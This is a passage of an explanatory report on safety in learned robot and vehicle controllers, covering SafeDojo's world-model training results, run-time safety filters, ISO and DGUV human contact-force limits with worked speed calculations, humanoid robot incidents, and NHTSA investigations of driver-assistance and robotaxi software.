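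For each suite, the developers trained the video model and the two scoring networks on 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with a collision. All the policies in the comparison started as the same version of OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. SafeVLA trains this policy further by model-free reinforcement learning with a limit on safety cost. AEGIS leaves the policy unchanged and adds a filter that changes dangerous actions, using a barrier function calculated from the positions and shapes of objects. WMPO trains the policy inside a world model, as SafeDojo does, but only for task success. The collision rates in the table are averages over the 16 tasks.

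| Method | Success, obstacle near target | Success without collision, near target | Any collision, near target | Success without collision, in path | Any collision, in path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 43.4% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% | 30.5% | 11.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 49.5% | 24.1% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 35.6% | 46.1% | 31.8% |
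| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.6% | 26.3% |

With the obstacle near the target, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in 53.25% of episodes, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. SafeDojo collided only slightly less often, so most of that lead came from completing more tasks. In the new layout, with the obstacle in the path, the success rates were 49.62% and 49.50%, and SafeVLA collided slightly less often. The results for each task are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per task and 800 in total. If so, SafeDojo's lead in the new layout was one episode.

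SafeDojo was still far from reliable. With the obstacle near the target, the arm finished the task without a collision in about 53% of episodes. It finished but hit the obstacle in 11%, hit the obstacle and failed in 16%, and failed without touching the obstacle in 20%. On some tasks, training did not make the arm safer. When it had to put soup and cream cheese in a basket, it collided in 64% of episodes, compared with 62% for the original policy. AEGIS collided in 12% of episodes on that task and had collision-free successes in 40%, compared with 24% for SafeDojo.

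AEGIS had the fewest collisions overall, but it completed only about a third of the tasks, fewer than the policy it was protecting. It also needs precise geometry and a calibrated camera, requirements that *SafeDojo* describes as impractical in open-ended settings. AEGIS might still be the best choice in the table when a collision would injure someone, since failing a task does less harm than injuring a person.

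SafeDojo did reduce accidents during training. One SafeVLA policy, trained for the suite that varies the object's starting place, produced 4,282 unsafe trajectories, while SafeDojo used only the 750 collected in advance. This supports the claim by Thomas and colleagues that a learned model can prevent some of a controller's accidents. But 750 collisions per suite would be far too many on a real robot.

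### Five tasks on real arms

All the collision examples came from simulation. To adapt the system to real Franka arms, the developers mixed the simulated data with 50 collision-free demonstrations for each of five tasks: putting a bowl on a plate, picking out an apple, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks, and stacking blocks with two arms. A box stood in the way each time. Each method had ten trials per task, or 50 in total.

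SafeDojo completed the task in 38 of 50 trials, and in 35 of the 50 (70%) it did so without touching the box. SafeVLA completed the task in 20 trials, 18 of them without a collision. With only 50 trials, SafeDojo's true rate of collision-free completion could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, but its lead over SafeVLA is too large to be mainly luck.

WMPO and WoVR also train inside a world model but have no safety cost, so they are better comparisons for judging the contact penalty. WMPO touched the box in 17 of its 26 successful trials and WoVR in 22 of its 33, while SafeDojo touched it in only three of its 38. This is good evidence that a penalty for imagined contact can change how a real arm moves, even when the examples of contact come from a simulator.

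It is less clear how far this carries over to other accidents. Simulators handle arms and boxes well, and SafeLIBERO records every contact automatically. There may be no good simulator for spilling sweets or tearing a bag, in which case somebody would have to cause the accidents and label them. SafeDojo also learns only whether contact happened, so a light brush and a hard blow get the same label, even though force matters a great deal when the obstacle is a person.

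### What the contact predictor looks at

If foresight prevents collisions, showing the contact predictor the imagined future should help it. The developers tried this on one simulated task.

| Input to the scoring networks | Task success | Success without collision | Steps per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current state and proposed actions | 60% | 48% | 203 |
| The same, plus predicted future states | 58% | 50% | 216 |
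| Predicted future states only | 52% | 36% | 217 |

Adding the predicted states made little difference to success and slowed the arm down. Relying on them alone was clearly worse. *SafeDojo* suggests that accumulated prediction errors make the scores noisier. The standard version therefore estimates the chance of contact directly from the scene and the planned movement, much as Kahn and colleagues' network did for their drone. It never looks for a collision in the generated frames. The video model simulates the arm's progress into new situations, where the contact predictor can judge the next eight steps.

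On held-out data, the contact predictor scored a step with contact higher than a step without it 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the suite. This measures only how well it ranks steps. Halving all its probabilities would not change the result, but it would halve every predicted cost, and rollouts that had been over budget might then pass.

At the end of training on the task used for these tests, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. In the full results for the same task, the arm collided in 28% of simulated episodes. Both figures can be correct because the cost depends on how long a contact lasts and how certain it is. Meeting the budget is therefore weak evidence that the arm avoids collisions, and the developers acknowledge that it does not establish that the safety constraint holds in deployment.

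### Keeping the model switched on

SafeDojo, like SMBPO, uses its model only during training. Nakamura and colleagues instead use a world model as a safety filter at run time.

They first train a network to give each compressed state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure, such as sweets on the table. They then estimate a value that also covers what can still happen:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

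Here z′ is the state the world model predicts after action a. V is negative for failures and for irrecoverable states. The program learns V and a matching safety policy inside the world model, with a discount factor to make the calculation converge. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If V for that state is at or below a small positive threshold, the safety policy acts instead.

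In one simulated recording, an arm reaching for a green block knocked over the red blocks on either side. The failure network flagged only step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 attempts at this task, the filter raised the share of safe successes from 64% to 80% and cut the share in which a red block fell from 36% to 20%. Another filter, which limits the estimated risk of an accident, had a 68% rate of safe success at one setting. A stricter setting cut its failures only from 28% to 22% and left the arm stuck in 70% of attempts.

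For the real bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of random movement, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets, and labelled the failures by hand. They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter, but there were only four spills with it, and three of those were of a single sweet. The same filter stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards, and it didn't interfere with a policy that already lifted the bag safely.

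A filter like this can protect a robot controlled by a policy its designers have never seen, or by a person with a joystick. Training inside the model can also make the robot better at its task, as it did for SafeDojo, while a filter can only override bad actions. The filter has to run its model at every step, 15 times a second for the bag, which would be difficult with a 14-billion-parameter video generator. It also takes over at the last moment, and its designers have to recalculate V whenever they add a new kind of accident. *SafeDojo*'s comparison didn't include such a filter, so there is no direct test of which approach prevents more harm. The two approaches can work together, and *SafeDojo* recommends adding run-time monitoring and human oversight to a policy trained in its video model.

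### Accidents the model doesn't predict

The filter for the bag still worked when Nakamura and colleagues changed the bag's colour or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The researchers suspect that the image encoder represented the new bag as similar to the old one, while the part that predicts movement had learned only how the old one behaved.

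*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore has the filter also override the policy when the world model's uncertainty about the proposed action is above a threshold. During training, the program treats uncertain transitions as failures, so the safety policy learns to avoid them. This could help when a robot is about to enter an unfamiliar situation. But a strange bag is unfamiliar from the start, so the safety policy may have no action that the model is sure about. Stopping might then be the safest response, unless the robot is already holding the bag upside down and the contents could fall out.

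*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, explains why a model that predicts well on average can still be unreliable for assessing safety. It describes a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses that path. A video model could generate a convincing video of the arm moving through the space where the obstacle stands. The review also warns that compression may discard details that matter for safety while keeping those that matter for reward. For example, the model could omit a glass at the edge of the table if the glass is irrelevant to the task.

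Missing data can also make a model too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated a crash as unavoidable wherever only a right turn could prevent it. This lowers performance but is fairly harmless. Leaving accidents out of the data is worse, because the model then has no reason to predict them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore say their world model needs some unsafe data.

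Training can make the model's mistakes more dangerous by selecting for them. Suppose 16 rollouts all carry a true collision risk of 30%, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest of the 16 estimates will be about 12% on average. A planner that picks that rollout will rate it safer than the others only because of prediction error. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's stated uncertainty, even if right on average, may likewise be wrong for the actions the planner selects. SafeDojo reduces the effect by reinforcing several rollouts in each group instead of picking the best, but it repeats the selection at every update.

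Testing the contact predictor on recorded data is therefore not enough. Its accuracy on the actions that the policy prefers after training matters more. In SafeLIBERO, researchers could replay those actions in the simulator and compare the actual contacts with the predicted ones. If the predictor had predicted most of the collisions, the remedy would be a higher penalty. If it had missed them, a higher penalty would do little, and a filter that used the same video model and contact predictor would probably miss them too.

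## How hard a robot may touch a person

SafeDojo's contact labels don't record how hard the arm hits, but Thomas and colleagues wrote of a robot colliding "rapidly". How much a collision harms a person depends partly on the robot's speed and mass, the shape of the part that hits, and where on the body it hits.

Factories long avoided the question by keeping people and robots apart. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan who climbed over a safety fence and was crushed by a robot arm. Unhooking the fence would have cut the arm's power. A robot that works beside people has no fence, so someone has to decide how much contact is tolerable.

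The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set limits on how hard a robot may touch a person in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. One of the working methods it covers is *power and force limiting*, in which a moving robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below a limit for the part of the body touched. ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications, and put the contact limits in a non-binding annex. According to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, the previous edition remains in force until spring 2027.

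The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the group that revised the standard, had illustrated this years earlier by asking whether a job is acceptable if the robot is weak and gentle but holding a knife. Her example appears in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*.

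### Where the limits come from

*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from Germany's statutory accident insurance organisation (DGUV), gives the limits that ISO used in ISO/TS 15066. Each part of the body has a pressure limit, which matters most for edges and corners, and a force limit, which matters most for broad or padded surfaces.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small, square-edged plunger against 100 people and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of the results. If "third quartile" has its usual meaning, about three-quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below the limit. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a summary by the American trade association A3, says the aim is for incidental contact to cause neither pain nor injury, which fits poorly with limits set this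 way.

The force limits have weaker support. DGUV's research institute derived them from 180 published sources, aiming to keep any injury below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a study led by the Fraunhofer IFF institute, calls these values preliminary and unverified and reports experiments meant to produce replacements.

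The Fraunhofer researchers tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. To imitate an impact, they let a pendulum weighing up to 20 kilograms swing against a body part held in place. They raised its speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, until the person reported pain. To imitate clamping, they pressed a block slowly against the skin until the person pressed a switch to release it. The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow.

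On arms and legs, pain began at forces well below those that cause injury, so a limit based on pain leaves some margin. Men and women had different thresholds in some parts of the body, so a single limit protects some workers better than others. Because all the subjects were between 16 and 67, the results provide no direct evidence about what a child can tolerate.

### Clamping and brief impact

The standards call a lasting force *quasi-static*, as when a robot presses someone's hand against a table, and a short one *transient*, as when it bumps an arm that is free to move away. For most of the body, DGUV allows twice as much force and pressure in transient contact as in quasi-static contact. It bases this factor on two older studies, which generally found that people tolerate more than twice as much.

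The table shows some of DGUV's limits, along with the stiffness of the springs it specifies for test devices. A range means that the limit differs between places in the same region.

| Body region | Clamping force | Brief impact force | Clamping pressure | Stiffness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 65 N | none given | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
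| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 160–210 N/cm² | 35 N/mm |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 50 N/mm |

A newton (N) is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object, so the clamping limit for the chest is about the weight of 14 kilograms. DGUV gives no higher limit for a brief blow to the face or skull than for clamping. It tells engineers to generally keep the robot away from the head and never let it touch the eyes or larynx.

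When clamping begins with an impact, the peak force must stay below the limit for brief contact, and the remaining force must stay below the limit for clamping. A robot that stops quickly but keeps pressing can meet the first limit and still exceed the second.

### From a force to a speed

A controller can set the robot's speed, but it can't directly set the force of an impact. Robotiq's *The New ISO/TS 15066 is Now Out, What’s Next?* explains that ISO/TS 15066 relates speed to force by treating each part of the human body as a spring.

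Suppose a robot with effective mass m_R and a body part with effective mass m_H approach each other at speed v. The robot's effective mass is the mass felt at the point of contact, which depends on the arm's pose and on what it is carrying. The *reduced mass* combines the two:

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The energy of their motion relative to each other is ½μv². The rest of their kinetic energy belongs to the motion of the pair as a whole, which the contact does not change. As the body part compresses by a distance x, it pushes back with a force F = kx and stores energy F²/(2k), where k is its stiffness. At the deepest point, the robot and the body part move at the same speed, so all the energy of their relative motion is in the spring:

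½μv² = F²/(2k)

Solving for speed gives

v = F / √(μk)

For the chest, F is 280 newtons in a brief impact and k is 25,000 newtons per metre. If a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a person whose back is against a wall, the chest can't move away, so m_H is effectively infinite and μ equals the robot's 10 kilograms. (DGUV's tests have the same arrangement because the measuring device must be fixed in place.) The square root of μk is 500, so the highest permitted speed is 280/500, or 0.56 metres per second. At that speed, the impact transfers 1.6 joules and compresses the chest by 11 millimetres. If the person is free to move and has an assumed effective mass of 40 kilograms, the limit rises to 0.63 metres per second.

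With the same 10-kilogram robot and a braced body, the speed limit is 0.70 metres per second for the abdomen and 0.32 for the hand. The abdomen tolerates less force than the chest, but its speed limit is higher because it is softer. If the robot picks up a 5-kilogram load, its speed limit for the chest drops from 0.56 to 0.46 metres per second.

The model also gives the time from first touch to peak force, (π/2)√(μ/k), which is 31 milliseconds for the braced chest. A controller that acts fifty times a second gets one or two actions in that time. To stop the arm within 31 milliseconds, the motors would have to decelerate it at 18 metres per second squared, more than three times the braking assumed for the arm and the cup. Backing off after sensing contact can shorten the clamping that follows, but most of the protection against the first blow has to come from moving the arm slowly enough before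 contact.

The robot's shape can lower the allowed speed further. If the whole 280 N reaches the breastbone through a one-square-centimetre edge, the pressure is 280 N/cm². The pressure limit there is 240 N/cm², twice the limit for clamping, so the robot must slow to 0.48 metres per second. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a draft on contact with machines in general, instead limits energy per area. The limit for its mildest class of brief contact is 0.18 joules per square centimetre. The 1.6-joule impact would meet that limit only if spread over at least about nine square centimetres.

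Real tissue absorbs some of the energy and stiffens as it compresses, so the Fraunhofer researchers call the spring model a considerable simplification. The model is useful for choosing a starting speed, but DGUV expects engineers to measure the forces in the contacts they consider likely.

### A violation measured in newtons

An engineer could give a learning controller the same limits as its definition of a safety violation. Whenever a rollout predicts that the robot touches a person, the program would set the safety cost to

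c = 1 if v√(μk) > F_max, and 0 otherwise

Here v is the predicted speed of approach just before contact, and F_max is the limit for the body part. The pressure limit would need a similar test. The model predicts the motion up to the moment of contact and the formula converts speed to force, so the model doesn't have to predict contact forces, which Thomas and colleagues left out as hard to model.

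A limit on force also makes fewer states irrecoverable than a ban on contact does. The arm moving at one metre per second needed ten centimetres to stop before the cup, but it needs only seven centimetres to slow to 0.56 metres per second. At fifty actions a second, the model has to predict five steps ahead instead of ten.

The cost counts violations instead of averaging the force, so one hard blow still counts even when the average is low. If an arm touches someone nine times with 100 N and once with 1,800 N, the average is 270 N, which is below the chest limit, although one blow was more than six times that limit.

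The model still has to predict a good deal about the person, including which body part the robot arm will meet and how fast that part will be moving. If a worker with a braced forearm slides a hand towards the robot arm at 0.3 metres per second, the robot arm can approach at only 0.02 metres per second before the combined speed reaches the limit for the hand. If the worker moves faster than the limit, the system will record a violation even when the robot arm is stationary, and the controller may learn to retreat from people or to stop working near them. An engineer could count only the robot's own speed, but that measure would no longer reflect the force on the person.

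The model must also predict whether something is behind the body part. If a free hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, again an assumed figure, the 10-kilogram robot could touch it at up to about 1.4 metres per second. If the same hand is flat on a table, the limit is 0.32 metres per second. In a camera image, a hand resting on the table may look much like one held just above it.

Engineers can avoid these predictions by assuming the worst. If they keep this 10-kilogram arm below head height and limit it to 0.32 metres per second, it stays within the force limits for the rest of the body when it hits someone standing still. DGUV similarly allows testers to use one stiff spring to represent the whole body below the neck. So for a known robot with blunt surfaces, a fixed speed limit provides much of the safety without a learned model. Prediction mainly lets the arm work faster, because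 it can move at one metre per second when nobody is near and slow down in time. This is useful because a one-metre reach takes about three seconds at the lower speed, but prediction errors then create a new risk of injury.

Among the systems that learn from predicted or real collisions, Kahn and colleagues' drone planner came closest to this kind of penalty, because it penalised faster crashes more heavily, but it had no limit based on what a body can tolerate. SMBPO, SOOPER and SafeDojo have no limit in newtons either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found a similar gap. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and recent work emphasised collision avoidance, flexible mechanisms and the handling of faults and falls, but researchers were slow to take up the main safety standards.

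### Two kicks in China

Videos of humanoid robots kicking people spread widely in 2026. Whether they are evidence about learned policies depends on who or what was controlling the robots.

In June, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a small boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China*, citing *Shanghai Daily*, reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained about the staff's slow reaction. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) says that the boy leaned in close while the robot was performing a spinning kick, and describes such shows as displays of programmed moves. An operator may have started the routine by remote control, but that would not mean that a person or a learned policy chose to kick the boy.

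Lim estimates the force of a G1's kick at about 100 N. That is less than half of DGUV's limit for a brief impact to the abdomen, yet the boy doubled up in pain. The estimate is probably too low. With a stiffness of 10 N/mm, a foot with an effective mass of only 1 kg produces 100 N at 1 m/s, and a spinning kick is surely faster. Even if the estimate is right, the limit was meant for adult workers.

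On 7 September, another humanoid kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand during a demonstration in Shaoxing. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), he had started the robot's program a few seconds earlier. He dodged another movement, and the robot finished with what looked like a martial-arts bow. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, citing Reuters, reports that he was unhurt. The bow suggests that the robot completed its routine regardless of where he stood, but the video isn't enough to confirm this. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) says that the developers blamed faulty control feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. RT is a Russian state outlet, and the other two reports do not confirm the explanation.

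A learned policy may have kept either robot balanced during its kicks. But nothing in these accounts suggests that a controller predicted the contact and went ahead, or tried to predict it and failed. A better model of the robot's own movements would not have helped unless the robot could also detect people and interrupt its routine. A barrier a few metres from the robot would have protected the boy without any prediction.

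### Cutting the power

Switching off the motors is a good last resort for an arm bolted to the floor, if its brakes hold it in place, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* quotes Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warning that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers say they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but some models now weigh close to 90 kilograms.

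The contact limits show how serious a fall could be. If an 80-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, a fall releases about 700 joules, whereas the impact that just met the chest limit transferred 1.6 joules. A person under the robot would not absorb all of this energy, but the robot would then be lying on them. It weighs 785 N, and the clamping limit for the chest is 140 N, so even a fifth of its weight would exceed the limit.

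A balancing robot therefore needs a fallback policy that keeps working during an emergency. Neura Robotics makes a humanoid of this weight. Its founder, David Reger, says that after a fault such as a failed knee, the robot tries to regain its balance and collapses onto itself if it can't. Other firms avoid the problem by putting the arms on a wheeled base with the battery low down.

Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5, presented on 15 September, has new sensors and algorithms for recognising people nearby and can stop or sit to avoid a collision (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It also signals with lights or sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling makes sense because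 the robot then has less far to fall if it loses power.

The robot has to start kneeling early, however. If it is 1.7 metres tall and takes one second to kneel, it must detect someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second from 3.2 metres away to be down before they come within range of a fall. Near a corner, it may not see that far. The safety claims for Digit 5 come from Agility. The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites, but its earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safely the new model works among people.

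Existing standards offer limited help. The engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most of them assume a robot is fixed in place or stable without power. ISO noted in its proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines.

The new standard will be ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, and Mint reports that ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a robot performing for children at an amusement park. It also leaves out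 robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control.

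## Cars on the wrong side of the road

The correct side of the road differs between France and Britain, unlike the meaning of a 280-newton limit on a blow to the chest. An engineer can test for a collision using only the positions and shapes of two objects, but a test for wrong-side driving also requires the country, the direction of each lane and the meaning of the painted lines. Some of this information changes from day to day. Roadworks can put both directions of traffic on one half of a road, and some cities reverse a lane between the morning and evening rush hours.

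The law also sometimes allows a car to be entirely on the wrong side of a solid white line. Britain's Highway Code forbids drivers to cross one on their side of the centre, but makes exceptions, if it is safe, for passing a stationary vehicle or overtaking a bicycle, a horse or a road-maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less.

### Passing a parked lorry

Suppose a road has one lane in each direction, each 3.25 metres wide, and a lorry 2.5 metres wide is parked against the kerb. A car that passes the lorry with a metre of clearance has to drive entirely in the oncoming lane. It travels 40 metres in that lane, which takes five seconds at 8 metres per second.

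An engineer could set a fixed penalty rate for being over the centre line. Suppose the controller loses one point per second of delay and p points per second on the wrong side. If a stopped lorry will block the lane for another 25 seconds and passing it takes 5 seconds on the wrong side, the controller will pass only if 5p is less than 25, so p must be below 5. Now suppose there is a slow queue at a junction, and driving past it on the wrong side would take 10 seconds and save 60. To prevent this, p must be above 6, so no value of p allows the legal manoeuvre and also prevents the illegal one.

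Adjusting the penalty with a Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because jumping the queue saves six seconds for every second on the wrong side, while passing the lorry saves only five. So as the penalty falls, the car starts jumping queues before passing lorries.

A hard rule against crossing the line keeps the car behind the lorry for as long as the lorry stays. It can also make an accident worse. The car that was 18 metres from a pedestrian could no longer stop, but it might still have swerved into an empty oncoming lane. SMBPO gives every violation the same value, so if the engineer's list of violations includes crossing the line, the swerve scores slightly worse than hitting the pedestrian. This is because the car would cross the line before it reached the pedestrian, and discounting makes earlier penalties count for more.

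The remaining option is a rule with exceptions. The car may cross the line if a parked vehicle blocks its lane, the markings allow it, and the oncoming lane will stay clear until the car is back on its own side. Prediction is most useful for the last condition. An oncoming car at 14 metres per second covers 70 metres in the five seconds it takes to pass the parked vehicle, so the car needs at least 110 metres of clear road at the start, plus a margin. At ten actions a second, the controller has to predict 50 steps ahead, five times as far as SMBPO's rollouts.

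The first condition is hard to check because a lorry that is unloading and a lorry at the back of a queue have the same shape and position, and both are stationary. The car has to judge whether the lorry is about to move, and the evidence may be a flashing hazard light or a traffic signal 80 metres ahead. The lorry may also pull away while the car is beside it on the wrong side of the road. The exception then no longer applies, so the rule must also specify whether the car should finish the manoeuvre or drop back.

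### Tesla's driver-assistance software

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Despite its name, FSD requires a driver to supervise it at all times, and the driver remains responsible for the car. NHTSA's opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

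The two most common kinds of report concern red lights and opposing lanes. In 22 reports, a Tesla allegedly entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn onto a road despite wrong-way signs. Eleven reports describe cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for going straight. Some reports allege more than one kind of error, so these categories overlap. In some cases the car seems to have moved into an opposing lane with little warning, leaving the driver little chance to intervene.

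The figures don't show how often FSD makes these mistakes. There was about one reported incident for every 50,000 vehicles, but most reports came from owners who chose to complain, and many of the 2.9 million cars may seldom have been driven with the software on. Calculating a useful rate requires the distance driven with FSD engaged, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide in December 2025.

By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and four media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include what the software perceived of the signs and lane markings, whether this was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and which lane the car planned to enter. The answers could show whether the car misread the road, used a wrong map, or had the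 right information and planned to cross anyway. These faults look alike from outside, and better prediction of other cars would not obviously fix any of them.

In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time to respond to NHTSA's information request. According to NHTSA, a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, many of them unrelated to traffic violations. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave the company until 13 April to describe its own tests and any changes to the software. In October 2026, Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) mentioned the investigation but reported no outcome.

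This case is easy to confuse with a separate NHTSA investigation of FSD, which concerns driving in poor visibility, not traffic violations, as Electrek explains. In March 2026, NHTSA moved that investigation to the stage that typically comes before a possible recall and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

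A recent death is also hard to classify. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. Tesla's data show that a driver-assistance system was engaged, but the details are redacted. The car may have drifted across, the system may have steered it across, or the driver may have been steering. Each would call for a different remedy, and the public record doesn't show which happened.

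### Robotaxis that crossed the line or hit something

The robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software in 332 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions. The recall began with an incident on 26 August, when a robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of the oncoming traffic lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) records 62 unnecessary crossings up to 5 December, none of which caused a collision. Zoox corrected part of the problem in November and had installed a further update on all its cars by 19 December.

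The word "unnecessarily" matters because the company still wanted its cars to cross the line when necessary. It named three causes of unnecessary crossings: "mislabeled double parked vehicles", unexpected changes of route, and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking a junction. The first resembles the lorry example. If the software labels a car in a queue as double-parked, a sensible exception for passing double-parked vehicles sends the robotaxi into the opposing lane for no reason. The other two suggest that a controller can also cross the line while working toward a different goal.

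Comparing Zoox's 62 crossings in 332 vehicles with the 22 reports about 2.9 million Teslas would be misleading. Zoox searched its own driving data and counted partial crossings, while most of the Tesla reports came from drivers who had to notice the error and report it.

The closest recent case for collisions is Avride, whose cars carry passengers for Uber in Dallas. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after Avride's fleet of about 200 vehicles had 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. An operator was in the driver's seat in every crash. The agency says the crashes may show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

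One Avride car tried to avoid a parked truck and hit a van while changing lanes, EVwire reports, and another clipped the open door of a parked pickup, according to The Next Web. A better forecast of the van's movement might have prevented the first crash. The investigation does not mention driving against traffic, so it is evidence only about collisions.

Some traffic violations don't appear in crash statistics. In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition lists four incidents and no crashes. Infobae reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after a school district in Austin complained that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times. In both cases, the same movement can be legal or illegal depending on a sign, the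 time or the lights on a bus.

Companies can also decide which rules their software follows. In October 2025, Tesla released an optional driving profile called "Mad Max" that ignores speed limits, according to Infobae. If a car speeds in this mode, its software may be doing what its designers intended.

None of this is evidence about reinforcement learning, because NHTSA's documents on Tesla, Zoox and Avride don't describe how the companies trained their software. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of FSD describe a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced hand-written code for city streets. This suggests that the network learned largely by imitating human drivers, but it doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. The Tesla investigation also covers earlier versions with more hand-written code. Nobody outside Tesla can trace a wrong-side incident to a training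 method without knowing the software version and the fault.

### Predicting the other cars

Research on reinforcement learning for driving has mostly focused on avoiding collisions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) trained a controller to turn at a junction without signals. It could wait, or go with one of three accelerations. Before each choice, the program predicted every car's movement until the end of the turn, assuming that the other cars would keep their speed. It surrounded each predicted position with a margin that grew with time. If an acceleration would make the car's predicted region overlap another car's, the program removed it from the choices.

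Reinforcement learning then chose among the remaining actions. Isele and colleagues trained one network to keep as far as possible from other cars, and another to make other cars brake as little as possible. Each network trained on 20,000 simulated turns, with no recorded collisions. The first network learned to keep larger distances. In light traffic it often waited a little after the program had classified the road as safe, while in dense traffic it tended to take the first gap. Isele and colleagues also tested this network on an autonomous car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California.

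Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the record. It limits the chance that any of m other cars leaves its predicted region to

m / (2κ²)

where κ is the size of the margin, measured in standard deviations of the random part of the other driver's movement. In the paper's own example κ is 7.6, so the limit is about 0.9% for one car and 4% for five. Reducing it to 0.01% for a single car would take a κ of 71. With the example's random error of 3 metres, the car would need a gap of more than 200 metres. Isele and colleagues also assume that other drivers behave much as they did in the data and don't try to cause a crash.

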